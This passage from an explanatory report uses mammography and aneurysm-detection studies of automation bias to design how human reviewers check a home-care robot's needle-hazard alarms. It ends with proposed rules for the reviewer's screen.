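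Moher and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a conspicuous item that was never the target also made people stop searching sooner and miss more. A robot's display should therefore leave out anything bright that is irrelevant to the decision, such as boxes around every cup and chair the robot recognises.

### Radiologists and false marks

Expertise seems to partly protect people from automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI marks, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

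At the places the AI falsely marked, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings without the AI and 23% with it. With the AI, they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these 30 findings, up from 9. The three most experienced radiologists rated 63% of the places as certainly clear both with and without the AI.

The software still helped overall. The nine radiologists found 97% of aneurysms with it and 88% without it, their specificity stayed at 79%, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. But Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. They also encouraged trust by first showing the radiologists five correct examples, and told them to look at the software's marks before the original scan.

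A reviewer can therefore accept too many alarms as well as reject too many. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled by possible legal consequences to follow up a mark they doubted. If a home-care company disciplines reviewers only for missed needles, they might accept nearly every alarm, which would make the review pointless.

### Wording, timing and warnings

The software can show a message instead of marking the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four versions on 152 people without medical training. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 healthy images. On flagged images, the message was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". Some groups saw no message on the other images, while others saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

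People missed more cancers when every image had a message. The version with the fewest misses showed "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others. False messages led to more false alarms, but the overall false-alarm rate did not differ reliably between the four versions.

The case for staying silent on cleared images is stronger than the case for definite wording. Averaged over the experiments, miss rates did not differ reliably between "present" and "likely". In the group that saw "Cancer Likely" only on flagged images, people missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Definite wording may also lose its effect faster in a home. The experiment lasted about half an hour, and 18% of its "present" messages were true, whereas only 6% of the robot's alarms would be. "Check the left side of the table" is accurate every time and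 tells the carer what to do.

The timing of the marks also matters. Kunar had 20 people search mammograms at 10% prevalence, with marks shown either from the start or only after they had given a first answer. They missed 29% of cancers with immediate marks and 21% with delayed ones, with no reliable difference in false alarms. Delayed marks led to fewer misses in this experiment even though people may search less carefully when they expect help later. An eye-tracking study that Kunar cites found that people expecting later help looked at less of the image on the first pass.

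Nearly all of that gain came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Delaying the marks made no reliable difference when a cancer had no mark, so a delay does little to help people catch hazards the robot fails to mark. With the delay, people also missed slightly more of the correctly marked cancers, 11% instead of 6%. When the marks were optional, people chose to see them on only 34% of images and missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, though they also raised fewer false alarms.

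Warnings have a limited effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments with 40 people each, in which some people were told about the benefits of the marks and others about their dangers. A mild warning changed nothing. A strong warning that the marks were often wrong and should be ignored reduced both misses and false alarms on wrongly marked images at 50% prevalence, but only false alarms at 10% prevalence. A training slide about over-reliance is therefore unlikely to help reviewers catch more needles.

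### Large mammography trials

Real screening with AI has gone better than these experiments might suggest. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI arm, described in AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

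*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, with 44% less reading work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms, so a looser criterion alone doesn't seem to explain the higher detection rate.

The trial also measured misses by counting interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* defines as cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next scheduled one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was no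 worse.

MASAI is good evidence for having a trained person look at every image with AI support. It provides little evidence about reviewing only alarms, because no woman's result depended on the software alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The two versions gave the top score to 87% and 94% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only about 45% of interval cancers. A service that reviewed only top-scoring images would not have shown a radiologist the other 55% or so.

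The software's accuracy may also explain part of the difference from the laboratory. At the error rates in the first mammogram experiment, marks that covered 94% of cancers would cut a person's miss rate from 10.2% to 6.8%, as long as people did not rely on the marks more.

### What a robot operator lacks

A mammogram doesn't change while a radiologist studies it, and a woman can return for more tests days later. But a resident may step on a lancet ten minutes after the robot photographs it. When the hazard comes from the robot's own next movement, a remote reviewer has only seconds to respond, though the radiologists in the aneurysm study took more than two minutes per scan even with AI.

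Screening services also have several human readers, while most homes have one carer, who is usually doing something else. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that German screening requires two independent radiologists and sometimes a consensus conference. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they couldn't rely on it too much. Any image above a set AI score then went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

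Finally, a screening service eventually learns about many of its misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31% of them. Such reviews can also expose errors by the software. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the AI had correctly identified 16 of 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong place in 11. By contrast, a needle that the robot misses is usually thrown away or lost, and nobody connects it to an earlier photograph.

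### Let the reviewer add alarms

In the example home, a reviewer can do more good by searching scenes just below the threshold than by vetoing alarms. Suppose every score above the usual threshold of 2.27 alerts the carer directly, and the reviewer sees the roughly 11 scenes a day that score between 1.50 and 2.27. The detector alone would miss 23 of every 100 hazards, and these scenes contain 17 of those 23. A random sample of 11 cleared scenes a day would contain only one of the 23.

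| Arrangement | Hazards caught | False alarms that reach the carer |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 77% | 2.3 a day |
| Reviewer can veto alarms | 54% | Fewer than 2.3 a day |
| Reviewer can add alarms from the 11 scenes | 88% | 2.9 a day |

The last two rows assume that the reviewer misses 30% of visible hazards, and the last row also assumes that the reviewer wrongly reports 5% of harmless scenes. Because only about 1 in 330 of these scenes contains a hazard, the reviewer may miss more than 30%. If the reviewer missed 50%, the total would still be 85%. A reviewer would have to look at about 4,000 extra pictures a year, so the software should crop them to the suspicious object where it can.

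This method can't find hazards to which the detector gives a very low score, such as a type of lancet it has never seen. For those, the operator needs a random sample of cleared scenes, which will catch very few hazards but can measure how many are missed. About 1 cleared scene in 4,300 contains a hazard, so a sample needs some 43,000 scenes to include ten. At 20 scenes a day, one home would take almost six years to supply that many, but 100 similar homes would take three weeks. If reviewers miss 30% of the hazards in the sample, dividing the number they find by 0.7 estimates the true number. The operator can measure the reviewers' miss rate by mixing staged hazards into the sample.

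The evidence on marks and messages suggests several rules for the reviewer's screen:

1. Show the scene without marks and ask for an answer. Then always show the marks and ask again.
2. Never label a scene "clear". Mix random and near-threshold scenes so that their order reveals nothing about the score.
3. After the reviewer has judged a marked object, ask for a check of the rest of the scene.
4. Offer "can't tell" as an answer, and have the robot take a closer picture or alert the carer when the reviewer chooses it.
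5. If the operator does allow vetoes, let a reviewer dismiss an alarm only when the chance of a hazard seems to be below about 1%, the detector's own threshold.
6. Set a time limit. If nobody answers within a minute or two, the alarm should go to the carer, and the robot should keep away from the object in the meantime.
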